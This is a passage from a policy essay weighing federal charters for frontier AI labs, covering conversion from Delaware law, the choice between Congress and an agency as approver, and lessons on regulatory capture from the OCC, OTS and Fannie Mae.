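Politicians have good reason to spare small companies the full burden of regulation. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praised the FRONTIER Act for tying coverage to heavy investment and leaving start-ups alone. amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter, argues that a company with $5 billion in revenue can absorb delays and paperwork that would ruin a lab of 12 engineers. A charter would burden such a lab even more, since it would need new directors and lawyers before it could run an experiment.

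But an exemption for size should not leave the government powerless. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders against any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Such orders could apply to Safe Superintelligence if it had crossed the compute threshold, but not to the small team in this example, because the bill does not count a company below that threshold as a frontier developer.

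A better approach is to let the authority designate a model after tests show that it has a dangerous capability listed in the law. The small lab would then need a licence for that model, with security and release conditions, but could keep its board and state charter. To find such models, the authority would need the power to test models from companies it does not charter, and the law would need to require labs to report dangerous results.

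### Converting a Delaware company

If the federal charter is a permission, a lab can keep its Delaware charter, change its governance to meet the federal terms and apply. If it fully replaces the Delaware charter, the company must leave Delaware law without ceasing to exist. Federal banking law offers a model for this, under which a state bank can become a national bank if shareholders with at least 51% of its stock vote for it, the federal regulator approves and the conversion does not violate state law.

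**Shareholder consent.** The board would propose the conversion and the shareholders would vote. Since 2022, Delaware has let its companies convert into corporations of another jurisdiction by majority vote instead of requiring a unanimous one. Mark Zuckerberg could approve or defeat the proposal alone at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin could do so together at Alphabet. OpenAI would need the support of its nonprofit as well as its investors.

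**Contracts and debt.** The law should state that the federal company is the same legal person as the Delaware company it was converted from. Its contracts, debts, patents and pending lawsuits would then continue, and California could still pursue its case against OpenAI. Some loans and supply contracts let the other party demand repayment or leave if a company's legal form or control changes. Congress could cancel those rights when only a required conversion triggers them, but a foreign court might still enforce them under its own country's law. Labs would need to check those contracts and negotiate waivers before converting.

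Investors in private companies often hold special shares that let them veto certain changes or entitle them to be paid first if the company is sold. A conversion that preserved these rights would be fairly simple. If the charter took some away, Delaware law might require a separate vote by the holders of those shares. Investors who object to a conversion can also sometimes ask a Delaware court to make the company buy their shares at fair value. The OpenAI nonprofit's stake implied that the company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so buying out holders of 5% would have cost about $25 billion. Delaware generally denies this buyout right for listed shares, and a federal law could deny it for required conversions.

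OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware should carry over into its federal charter so that the company can't use the conversion to drop them. The nonprofit would remain a Delaware charity, and its directors could agree to the conversion only if they believed it served the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI would also have to notify California if the conversion changed its mission or weakened the nonprofit's rights.

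A listed company such as Anthropic would have to send shareholders a detailed explanation before the vote and arrange for the exchange to list the federal company's shares. The SEC lets companies make some moves between states without registering their shares again, but only if the sole purpose is to change the company's legal home. A conversion that also rewrote the board's powers might not qualify, so Congress should write its own exemption. Without lawsuits, the process can be quick. In April 2024, Tesla asked its shareholders to approve a move to Texas, and it converted that June. Tripadvisor announced a move to Nevada in 2023, but shareholders sued, and Delaware's Supreme Court did not rule for the company until February 2025.

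The FRONTIER Act gives developers a year from enactment, or 90 days from when they first qualify, whichever is later, to publish their safety plans. Ninety days would be too short for a listed company to convert. But a long delay is also dangerous, and Hashim and colleagues criticise another bill, the SAFE AI Act, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Congress could set separate deadlines for safety and conversion. A lab would register within 30 days and receive a provisional charter that imposed the safety terms immediately, then have 18 months to convert. A lab that missed the conversion deadline would have to stop training new frontier models but could keep serving existing customers.

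Congress can draft the law to avoid most of these problems, but controlling shareholders could still block a conversion by voting no. Under a mandatory law, they would then lose their American frontier business, so most would probably agree to convert. Zuckerberg might not, because Meta could buy models from another company and keep its advertising revenue. Congress could convert companies without a shareholder vote, but that would strengthen shareholders' claims for compensation.

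Delaware could also block conversions. Its current law lets companies leave, which weakens any objection based on the 1935 *Hopkins* decision about converting savings associations without a state's consent. But its legislature could amend that law to exclude federal conversions, and the state's income from incorporation gives it a reason to do so. A federal permission would avoid a dispute with Delaware, although founders would still have to agree to any term that reduced their voting power.

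## Choosing who grants the charter, and the risk of delay

Even if a lab's founders agree to convert, someone must approve its new charter. Rep. Jayapal would divide approvals between Congress and her proposed Authority, depending on whether the lab is valued above or below $1 billion. Congress could instead send every application to an agency and decide whether to keep a right to overturn the agency's decisions. These options differ most in how long approval takes and how many people can delay it.

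| Approving body | Steps | Where an application can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, by special charter | A member introduces a bill for one company, committees vote on it, both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it | Nobody sponsors the bill, a committee chair never schedules it, 41 senators block a vote, the president vetoes it, or the two-year Congress ends and the bill expires |
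| An agency applying a statute | The company applies, the agency checks that the file is complete, invites comments, investigates, and then approves or refuses | The agency keeps asking for information, lacks the staff or members to decide, or has to defend its decision in court |
| An agency whose decision Congress can overturn | The agency approves the charter, which takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a resolution against it | Any of the agency's delays, followed by the waiting period |

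The third route would give Congress little control. Congress already reviews large arms sales this way, usually with 30 days to object, and it has never stopped a sale by passing a resolution. In 2019 both chambers voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and President Trump vetoed the resolutions. A resolution against an AI charter would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Since the president can now fire the heads of most agencies, he would rarely object to a charter they had granted.

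Congress would also have to write a new procedure for these resolutions. The Congressional Review Act, its usual tool for cancelling agency rules, excludes decisions that approve a particular company's corporate structure.

### Why the states gave up special charters

In the early nineteenth century, most American businesses needed their own act of a state legislature to incorporate. A charter could be worth a fortune, especially to a bank, so legislators had something valuable to sell. In 1812 New York's governor, Daniel Tompkins, suspended the legislature for nearly two months because he believed promoters of a new bank were bribing its members, but the legislators granted the bank its charter when they returned.

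New York tried to solve the problem in 1821 by requiring a two-thirds vote for each charter. This made charters harder to get and so more valuable to their holders. The Albany Regency, the political machine that dominated the state, steered bank charters to its allies. Existing companies also had good reason to lobby against charters for their competitors.

Special charters also took up a lot of legislators' time. Pennsylvania granted more than 2,000 of them to businesses between 1790 and 1860. A company that wanted to raise more capital or enter a new business often had to go back to the legislature for an amendment.

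General incorporation solved these problems by taking the decision away from legislators, so nobody had to bribe them for a charter. New York passed a general law for manufacturers in 1811 and one for banks in 1838. Louisiana banned most special charters in its 1845 constitution, and other states gradually followed, including Delaware in 1897.

An AI law cannot fully copy this solution, because somebody has to judge whether a lab's board and safety arrangements are good enough. Congress had the same problem with banks. Renewal of the First Bank of the United States' special charter failed by a single vote in each chamber in 1811, and Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832. When Congress returned to chartering banks in 1863, it wrote general conditions and had an official apply them.

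### How the OCC charters a national bank

That official's agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), is still the only federal agency that charters profit-seeking companies. The OCC's *Comptroller's Licensing Manual* (2021) describes the process. A bank's founders normally meet OCC staff before applying. They then submit a business plan, along with financial reports and fingerprints from the people who will run or control the bank. They also publish a notice in a local newspaper, and the public usually has 30 days to comment. Examiners interview the founders and may also talk to community groups and competitors.

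The OCC considers whether the managers are competent and whether the bank has enough capital, can make a profit and will operate safely. It also looks at how the bank will meet its community's need for credit. The OCC aims to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application.

A successful applicant first gets preliminary approval, usually with conditions. It then has 12 months to raise its capital and 18 months to open, and it cannot do any banking until the OCC gives final approval and issues the charter. The founders learn whether officials accept their plan before they spend heavily on it. The OCC also bars a proposed bank from paying anyone a fee that depends on the decision. An AI law should copy that rule, since such fees give lobbyists a strong reason to influence the process improperly.

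The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) lists applications and approvals for new banks in each year since 1990. The table shows the totals by period.

| Period | Applications | Approvals | Approvals as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | 1,194 | 997 | 84% |
| 2008–2010 | 79 | 50 | 63% |
| 2011–2024 | 48 | 25 | 52% |
| 2025 to August 5, 2026 | 40 | 21 | 53%, with some applications possibly still pending |

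From 2008 to August 2026 the OCC approved 96 new banks, fewer than the 116 it approved in 1998 alone. But refusals explain little of the drop in approvals. In 2012, 2014 and 2015, for example, the OCC approved no new banks because nobody applied.

Regulation was only part of the reason for the decline in new banks. Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, writes that regulatory hurdles made it harder to start a bank after 2008, but that research traces the decline to before that. Still, people who expect a long and expensive review may never apply, so a low number of refusals would not prove that an AI authority was open to new labs.

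The OCC has recently come close to its target for deciding applications. Its *Digital Assets Licensing Applications* lists an application from Catena, a company building financial services for AI agents, received on May 18, 2026. Catena got conditional approval 123 days later, on September 18, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Opens Three Bank Doors to Stablecoins and AI Agents* (2026). Mercury, a financial technology company, applied in December 2025 and got conditional approval on April 27, according to American Banker's *Fintechs asking for, and receiving, bank charters in 2026*. Augustus also applied that December and announced its approval on May 11, according to a National Mortgage News article of the same title.

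This speed may not last. In November, PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) warned that a surge of applications and a shortage of staff could create a bottleneck. Companies that already have charters could then win customers while their rivals waited.

A bank chartered by the OCC also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it takes insured deposits. According to Hare, Steelman and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*, the FDIC now aims to give contingent authorisation within 120 days and final approval within the following 12 months. The two agencies can work at the same time, but either can delay the bank. An AI law could avoid this by having one authority decide and requiring other agencies to advise it by a fixed date.

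Competitors can also sue. Legal 500's *Community Banks File Suit Against OCC Over Bank Charters To Crypto Entities* (2026) reports that an association of community banks sued on October 2, 2026, over an OCC rule that lets cryptocurrency companies get trust bank charters. The association argues that the OCC exceeded its powers by chartering companies that neither do ordinary banking nor act as trustees. An AI authority would face similar suits if Congress left "AI company" undefined.

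### The arithmetic of approval by Congress

In August 2025, the research firm CB Insights counted 498 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion. There are probably more now, and the count leaves out publicly traded companies such as Alphabet and Meta. If a law defined "AI company" broadly, Congress would have to vote on roughly 500 charters.

The 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, enacted 274 laws, many of which only named post offices. At that rate, Congress would need more than three and a half years to pass 498 charters, even if it passed nothing else. It has chartered only about 350 corporations by special act in its history.

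Jayapal's ten-year renewals would add to this. With 498 companies, Congress would have to pass an average of about 100 renewals every two-year term. If another 40 companies grew past $1 billion each year, it would have to pass about 180 new charters and renewals per term, or about two-thirds as many laws as the 118th Congress passed. The renewals would be bunched together, because the charters granted in the first few years would all expire at around the same time.

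The AI bills of 2026 suggest that even popular measures move slowly. Obernolte and Trahan first released the FRONTIER Act's rules in June as part of a 269-page draft. They split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that 11 bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". PYMNTS described another broad bill, from Obernolte and Ted Lieu, as something of a placeholder for the next Congress. Several committees would have had to vote on it with little time left.

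Congress could put hundreds of charters into one bill, as it often does with other business. This would save time, but members would barely examine each company, and a well-run lab could lose its charter because of a dispute about another lab.

If a narrow law required only six frontier labs to hold charters, Congress would vote six times at the start and then about once per term, so its workload would no longer be a serious objection. But each vote would still give individual members power over a company worth billions of dollars. A senator could withhold support until the lab agreed to build a data centre in the senator's state, a legal version of the bargaining that discredited special charters.

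A more dangerous flaw in renewal by Congress is that a charter could expire before Congress votes. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies to an agency for renewal on time generally keeps its old permission until the agency decides. The act expressly covers charters, but it does not apply to Congress. Under Jayapal's plan, a start-up could therefore keep operating while the Authority considered its renewal, but OpenAI could lose its right to operate if a filibuster blocked its renewal. A bill could fix this by extending the old charter until Congress voted, although a lab's opponents could then no longer end its charter by blocking a vote.

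Congress should therefore write the conditions and let an agency decide individual applications. Congress would still make the most important choices, such as what a lab's board must be able to do and when the agency must refuse a charter.

### The delay objection

An agency would be faster than Congress, but it could still be too slow for AI. Anthropic released models in February, May, August, September, October and November of 2025, or about one every 55 days. If each had needed a 120-day review, two or three would usually have been under review at once. The agency would often have approved models that Anthropic was about to replace.

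Companies change their structures quickly too. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, SpaceX acquired the combined company in February 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares that June. Three reviews of 120 days each would have taken almost 12 of those 15 months. Investors might have withdrawn or demanded better terms while they waited.

Delay would harm more than investors. American labs would wait while foreign ones kept working, and Saxena reports that competition with China is the argument Rep. Sam Liccardo hears against safety rules. Delay can also make a lab less safe. If every change to the charter needed approval, a company that wanted to give its safety committee more power would wait as long as one that wanted to abolish its committee.

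Officials have reasons to be slow even when they have enough staff. The public will know whom to blame if officials approve a lab that later causes a disaster, but will probably never notice what it lost if they delay a harmless lab for a year. A new lab would suffer most from this caution because it has less money to keep operating while it waits.

### Reviewing the company, not each model

A charter governs the company rather than each model it makes, which answers much of the objection about delay. The OCC reviews a bank's managers, capital and plans, and the bank can then make loans without asking permission for each one. Similarly, a lab could release six models a year under one charter, as long as it followed the charter's rules on testing and security.

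OpenAI's restructuring supports this reply. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, while the attorneys general of Delaware and California were still reviewing the restructuring. The review delayed OpenAI's new legal form but did not stop its research or sales.

The reply does not work for changes to a lab's structure, since reviewing them is the purpose of a charter. But the authority could review some changes more quickly than others. The FDIC has proposed treating some small bank mergers and reorganisations as approved after 21 days unless it asks for more information, according to Hare and colleagues. An AI authority could use the same rule when a lab opens an ordinary subsidiary or issues shares to its staff. A new controlling owner or a weaker safety committee would need a full review, while a change that only strengthened the safety committee could take effect immediately. Large mergers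 already have to wait for antitrust review, so the authority could examine the new owner during that period.

Jayapal can only partly rely on this reply because she would add release approval to the charter. Every high-risk model would then have to wait for approval, even if its maker already had a charter. The delay may be worthwhile for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but the release rule would cause it, not the charter.

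### Deadlines, provisional charters and default approval

A deadline does little if nothing happens when an agency misses it. The GENIUS Act of 2025, which regulates stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar), gave regulators a year to write the rules. They missed the deadline, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules*.

The OCC's proposed rules under the GENIUS Act set a stronger deadline for applications. The law firm Davis Polk says the process follows the one for national banks, except that a substantially complete application would count as approved after 120 days unless the OCC denied it. The OCC would have 30 days to tell applicants whether their applications were complete, according to JD Supra's *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Proposes GENIUS Act Implementing Rules*.

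An agency can still gain time by deciding that an application is incomplete. Another analysis on JD Supra notes that the 120 days would not start until the application was complete, and that the OCC could treat an application as new after a material change in circumstances. Law360's *OCC Warns Charter Hopefuls Against Incomplete Applications* reports that the OCC has also said it will return incomplete applications for bank charters and other approvals without reviewing them. Returning careless applications is reasonable, but an agency could abuse this practice to avoid a difficult decision. An AI law should list the documents that make an application complete and let the applicant challenge a returned application in court.

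A strict deadline may also push officials to refuse a lab just because they have run out of time. The GENIUS Act guards against this by allowing the OCC to deny an application only if the proposed activities would be unsafe or unsound. A similar limit would protect AI companies, but much would then depend on how the law defined "unsafe". The definition would need to settle, for example, whether a lab with excellent security is unsafe if its founder can dismiss anyone who objects to a release.

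Default approval is much riskier for frontier AI than for most businesses. If Congress cut the authority's budget, labs could get charters because the staff didn't have time to review their applications. The president could cause the same result by firing enough members to prevent a vote and waiting 120 days. For new banks, the OCC allows default approval only when the sponsor is a holding company whose main bank is in good standing. All other founders need an explicit decision.

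Default refusal would create the opposite danger. The same firings would then cause a lab to lose its right to operate, and no official would have to explain why.

A provisional charter avoids both extremes for labs that already exist. Similarly, under the OCC's stablecoin proposal, the agency could exempt companies from the new requirements if their applications were still pending when the law took effect. A provisional AI charter would be stricter because its safety terms would apply while the application was pending. It could also forbid the lab from changing its controlling owner or training a much larger model until the authority decided.

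New labs need a different rule because they have no customers to protect. Like a bank with preliminary approval, a new lab could raise money and hire staff, but it could not start frontier training until it had its charter.

The main danger of a provisional charter is that it becomes permanent. A lab doing well under temporary terms has little reason to finish its application, and officials will find it harder to refuse a company as more people come to depend on it. The limit on larger models would help, because a frontier lab that cannot train its next model soon falls behind. But it would also let officials punish a lab by never deciding on its application. Federal law already lets courts order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably, and a chartering law could define unreasonable delay as more than 180 days after a complete application.

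## Protecting the chartering authority from capture

A chartering authority is captured when the companies it oversees come to control it, or when politicians use it for private or partisan ends. Federal charters would make capture especially tempting, because one body would decide whether a lab may operate at all.

### How capture would happen

The existing labs could shape the entry rules. Their staff know more about frontier AI than most officials do, so Congress will ask for their advice when it writes the law. They could suggest rules that favor them without this being obvious. For example, requiring every applicant to show two years of safety audits sounds prudent, but only companies that already operate could meet that requirement.

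The authority could also come to depend on the labs for money and knowledge. If charter fees pay its salaries, losing a lab means cutting staff. If only the labs' engineers can explain the models, officials will tend to see the risks as those engineers do.

The president or members of Congress could use charters to reward friends and punish critics. The president can now fire most regulators, so a lab waiting for its charter to be renewed might avoid criticising him even if he never threatened it.

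Protecting the authority from capture by one group can make it more vulnerable to another. For instance, if Congress replaced company fees with an annual budget, influence over the authority would shift from the labs to politicians.

### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Until 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) chartered and supervised federal savings banks. UPI (2008) reported that the OTS depended on fees from the companies it regulated and competed with other regulators to oversee the largest ones.

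One of those companies was Countrywide Financial, the biggest mortgage lender in the United States. The OCC, which charters national banks, supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. In November 2006 Countrywide said it wanted a savings bank charter to deal with one federal regulator instead of two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006). American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* put the assets involved at $88.9 billion. Countrywide applied to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) on December 6, and the agency announced its approval on March 5, 2007, in *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007). Countrywide's fees would cover about 5% of the agency's budget.

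A former Countrywide executive later told The Washington Post, according to ProPublica, that the company also made the move because the OTS would be "more lenient". The OCC and the Federal Reserve kept loan officers at large banks from helping choose home appraisers, because a loan officer wants a valuation high enough for the loan to go through. The executive said the OTS promoted its looser reading of that restriction. The OTS's deputy director said the agency had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment.

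The switch probably did not ruin Countrywide, which had made many of its worst loans earlier and agreed to a rescue by Bank of America ten months later. Washington Mutual, the largest company the OTS supervised, is better evidence of how dependence affects a regulator. The bank's fees supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's budget, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), from a Senate hearing on the bank's collapse. Examiners criticised the bank's lending standards every year from 2004 to 2008. Each time the bank promised to improve, and the agency took no enforcement action until 2008. In a 2007 email, the agency's director called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

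The bank's lead examiner wrote in a 2005 email, quoted by Levin, that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" because the bank had not yet lost much money. The same reasoning would be dangerous in AI, because a lab can contain its experiments badly for years before anything escapes, and an inspector who waits for damage will act too late.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) depended on fees from a few very large companies, which could leave for another regulator. Fees alone do not explain its weakness, since they also fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, described companies' freedom to choose regulators as "a race to the weakest supervisor". Congress ordered the OCC to absorb the OTS by July 2011, as HousingWire reported.

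Under a mandatory federal charter, a frontier lab would have no rival American regulator to move to. But the chartering authority would depend on even fewer companies for funding than the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) did. If six labs shared its costs equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget, a larger share than the OTS got from Washington Mutual.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money to make more loans. Congress created Fannie Mae as a government agency in 1938 and turned it into a shareholder-owned company in 1968. It chartered Freddie Mac in 1970. Both had the public purpose of supporting the mortgage market, but also private shareholders who wanted profits.

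No law obliged the government to repay the debts of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But the Federal Reserve economist Wayne Passmore writes in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* that most of their lenders believed it would. The companies could therefore borrow more cheaply than competitors without a federal charter. *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs*, by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates that the federal subsidy to the two companies and the Federal Home Loan Banks was worth $23 billion in 2003. Nearly $20 billion of this went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. CBO estimates that they kept $6.3 billion, about a third of their share, instead of passing it on through cheaper mortgages.

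Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $174 million on lobbying in ten years, according to CNNMoney (2008). An analyst and long-time critic told CNNMoney that they had hired almost every lobbying firm in Washington, whether or not they used them. Their main regulator, set up by Congress in 1992, was funded by the two companies, but Congress had to approve its budget each year. The companies could therefore weaken the regulator by lobbying Congress over its budget, without influencing anyone who worked there.

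In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and eventually put about $190 billion into them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the two companies contributed to the crisis but were not a primary cause, and that they followed Wall Street into risky mortgages. Their history is therefore stronger evidence about lobbying and public backing than about who caused the crash.

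The government still controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In October 2026 the Treasury Secretary said the administration expected to address their ownership in 2027 or 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. Boursorama's *Fannie Mae et Freddie Mac s'effondrent* reported that their shares fell more than 20% after Democrats won Congress that November, because investors thought their release from government control had become less likely.

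Lenders might expect the government to rescue a chartered AI lab, especially if the law described its work as vital to national security. Congress could declare that it does not guarantee the lab's debts, but Fannie Mae's securities carried such a disclaimer and investors ignored it. A workable bankruptcy plan would be more convincing. It would need to specify who takes custody of the models and who pays the security staff while a court sells the rest of the business.

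### The dispute over crypto charters

The current argument about the OCC is about how far an agency can stretch its power to grant charters. Trust banks traditionally do fiduciary work, which means they manage property for clients and have a legal duty to act in those clients' interests. They generally do not take ordinary deposits. The OCC's regulation used to describe their business as "fiduciary activities". In early 2026 the agency replaced that with a phrase from the banking statute, "the operations of a trust company and activities related thereto", which it says also allows other kinds of business.

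Cryptocurrency companies have benefited most from national trust charters, which let them operate nationwide and escape many state laws without all the obligations of an ordinary bank. The community bankers who sued the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in October count 21 trust charters approved, at least conditionally, under the current Trump administration, according to the National Law Review's *ICBA Sues OCC Over Crypto National Trust Bank Charters* (2026). At least 13 of them involve crypto companies.

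The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2026) also objects, arguing in its February letter to the OCC that the agency treats its chartering power as "virtually unlimited". CSBS wrote that, by this logic, the OCC could charter a courier firm or an internet provider as a bank, since banks may offer those services. The OCC replies that Congress wrote "trust company" in this provision and "fiduciary" in others, so the terms need not mean the same thing.

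In this dispute, state supervisors stand to lose companies to the OCC, community banks face new competitors, and the OCC gains companies that pay it fees. An AI authority would have a similar reason to expand. If a federal charter offered relief from state law, thousands of businesses might seek to qualify as AI companies, and the authority could collect fees from all of them. Congress should therefore define which companies are eligible and forbid the authority to add new categories.

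One application also raised the problem of political favouritism. World Liberty Financial, a crypto company, is 38% owned by an entity linked to President Trump and members of his family, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Admin Grants Bank Charter to WLFI*. It applied for a trust charter in January 2026 and won conditional approval on August 14. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision a "brazen act of self-dealing". The OCC said career staff had reviewed the application, and that both the agency and its head, the Comptroller, had met their ethical obligations.

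The OCC approved similar companies with no such owner, so the approval does not prove favouritism. But the Comptroller could hardly have been neutral. Duke University's *Why the OCC’s Stablecoin Charter Push Is Illegal* (2026), a critical article published before the decision, pointed out that the president could dismiss him for refusing. The OCC also has no bipartisan board whose members might have objected. CNA's *US regulator approves bank charter for Trump-backed crypto company World Liberty Financial* reports that the public version of the application left out full details of the company's capital structure and business plans. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the agency had applied its usual standards.

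### Political pressure on AI labs in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each proposed federal AI rules, and they support opposite sides in elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws. The fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

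This rivalry makes it harder for the industry to write a law as a bloc. Anthropic's bill would also exempt small developers, the opposite of what the capture objection predicts. But once these companies held charters, they would share an interest in making charters hard to get.

The government has also pressured individual companies. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic then had to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for most of June, under the first American export controls on an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Around the end of that month OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick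 had reportedly warned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, not to release it without approval.

Real security concerns could justify holding back all three models. But no statute required approval for GPT-5.6 or set a test that it had to pass, so OpenAI had little to appeal against. Supporters of a charter can reply that politicians already have power over the labs, and that a law with published standards would make this power easier to check. Opponents can answer that a charter would let an angry president threaten the whole company instead of one model. Both are right, so the wording of the grounds for refusal and revocation is especially important.

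### Government shares in the labs

The Financial Times reported in the summer of 2026 that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. Sam Altman proposed that every leading American lab contribute the same share to a public fund, modelled on the one that pays Alaskans a yearly dividend from oil wealth. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and no other lab had agreed to contribute.

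Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June, when he filed a bill to put 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies in a public fund, which his office valued at $7 trillion. President Trump has also said he was exploring ways to give the public a stake. His administration took such a stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by converting federal grants into 9.9% of the company, as Tom's Hardware notes.

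Owning shares in the labs would give the government a reason to go easy on them, although the public has a reasonable claim to some of the profits from AI. If delaying a model would cut OpenAI's value by 10%, officials considering the delay would know, even if nobody mentioned it, that a 5% government stake would lose about $4.3 billion.

The government already has a financial interest in the labs because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, whichever company earns them. If a new lab takes customers from OpenAI, the Treasury can tax the new lab instead. But a government fund that owned shares only in today's leading labs would lose money, so the government would have a reason to keep the new lab out.

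If the government held half the votes in AI labs, as Sanders proposes, it might be able to order safety measures directly. But the chartering authority would then be supervising companies that its own government largely controlled, and courts might treat those companies as part of the government. A tax on AI profits would share the wealth with fewer conflicts of interest. If Congress insists on shares, they should carry no votes, and the managers of the fund that holds them should have no contact with the chartering authority.

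### Delaware's interest in incorporation

Supporters of a federal charter can also reply that state incorporation is open to capture. Delaware collects roughly $2 billion a year from businesses registered there, more than a quarter of its general fund, so it has good reason to keep them happy.

Delaware has changed its corporate law under pressure from companies that might incorporate elsewhere. After Tesla and SpaceX left for Texas, other companies considered leaving too, and in March 2025 the state made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Supporters said the change made the law more predictable. Founders control several frontier labs and could also threaten to leave a state, but they could not make that threat under a federal charter.

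The reply shows that state law is not neutral, but Delaware is less exposed to capture than a federal authority would be. Its annual franchise tax on a company cannot exceed $250,000, so the state depends on companies in general but hardly on any one lab. Its officials must accept every correct filing, so nobody needs to bribe or threaten them. A federal authority would have real discretion over a few very rich companies, so it needs stronger protection than Delaware's filing office.

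### Money and staff

Jayapal would fund her Authority through charter fees. This can work if the authority's budget does not fall when it punishes a lab. Congress could write a formula into the law that divides a fixed budget among the labs. If one lost its charter, a reserve would cover its share for a year, and the others would then pay more. The authority should also be able to spend the money without an annual vote, so that labs could not lobby Congress to cut its funding. In 2024, the Supreme Court upheld standing funding for another regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress could still review the total every few years.

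Officials who hope to work for a lab may avoid offending it. Federal law already bars some senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave government, from taking a job with a bank they examined. An AI authority could apply a similar rule to most of its technical staff, and could bar its members and anyone who decides applications from joining any chartered lab for two years. A longer ban for everybody would probably backfire, because specialists in frontier models have few possible employers and might refuse a government job that closed off most of them. New staff should also have to sell any shares they hold in AI companies.

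### Limits on political control

Staggered terms, under which one or two seats open each year, normally stop a president from replacing a whole board at once, but they now offer little protection because a president can fire the members. They would still help under a president who left members in place, so they are worth including, but Congress should not rely on them.

Conflict-of-interest rules could do more. Democratic senators have proposed barring presidents, vice presidents and their families from owning or controlling banks. An AI law should include a similar ban for chartered labs and extend it to senior White House staff. The problem is practical, since Musk worked in the White House in 2025 while he controlled xAI.

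The authority should publish each application, including ownership and board terms but not security secrets. It should also give written reasons for every decision, so that a refused lab can compare its treatment with that of its rivals. Finally, it should publish a record of any contact with the White House or members of Congress about a particular lab. A president could still pressure officials privately, but the officials would have to break the law to hide it.

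### What courts can and cannot correct

A lab that is denied a charter should be able to challenge the decision in court quickly. Competitors and state attorneys general should be able to challenge an approval, because a lab that gets improper favours will not complain about them. To limit delay, the charter could stay in force during that challenge unless a judge found a serious danger.

Courts are much less useful against an authority that fails to enforce its rules. They can strike down a decision that breaks the law, but under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they rarely order an agency to take enforcement action. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had all the power it needed over Washington Mutual and did not use it. Congress could require the authority to act when certain conditions are met. For example, if inspectors found the same serious fault in two successive inspections of a lab,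 the authority would have to issue a public order with a deadline for fixing it.

A second set of inspectors could also help if they had their own right of entry. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, was Washington Mutual's backup regulator, but according to Levin, the OTS denied the FDIC's examiner access to the bank's data and for months refused him space to work at the bank. For AI, Congress could give this role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and whose head the president cannot fire. The office would check the authority's inspections and report to Congress, but would not issue orders.

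### Easier terms for new labs

New labs would suffer most if incumbents gained control of the entry rules. The law could set lower fees for new labs and let them share a safety auditor. It should also bar the authority from refusing a charter on the grounds that the market already has enough labs, or from demanding a record of past audits that only an established company could have.

The crypto dispute shows how easier terms can go too far. In their suit, the community bankers say that two of their members spend more than $1.5 million a year on federal requirements, and that crypto trust banks don't have comparable costs. Established companies will always call easier terms unfair, and sometimes they will be right. A chartering law should reduce paperwork and fees for new labs but require the same security from all labs whose models are equally dangerous.

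## Writing the terms of the charter: purpose, boards and ownership

Even an authority that resists capture can enforce only the terms in the charter. Congress wrote many of the relevant clauses in 1962 for the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company authorised to build a commercial satellite network. Comsat's history shows that a clause can look strong but have little effect.

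### A purpose clause that a court can apply

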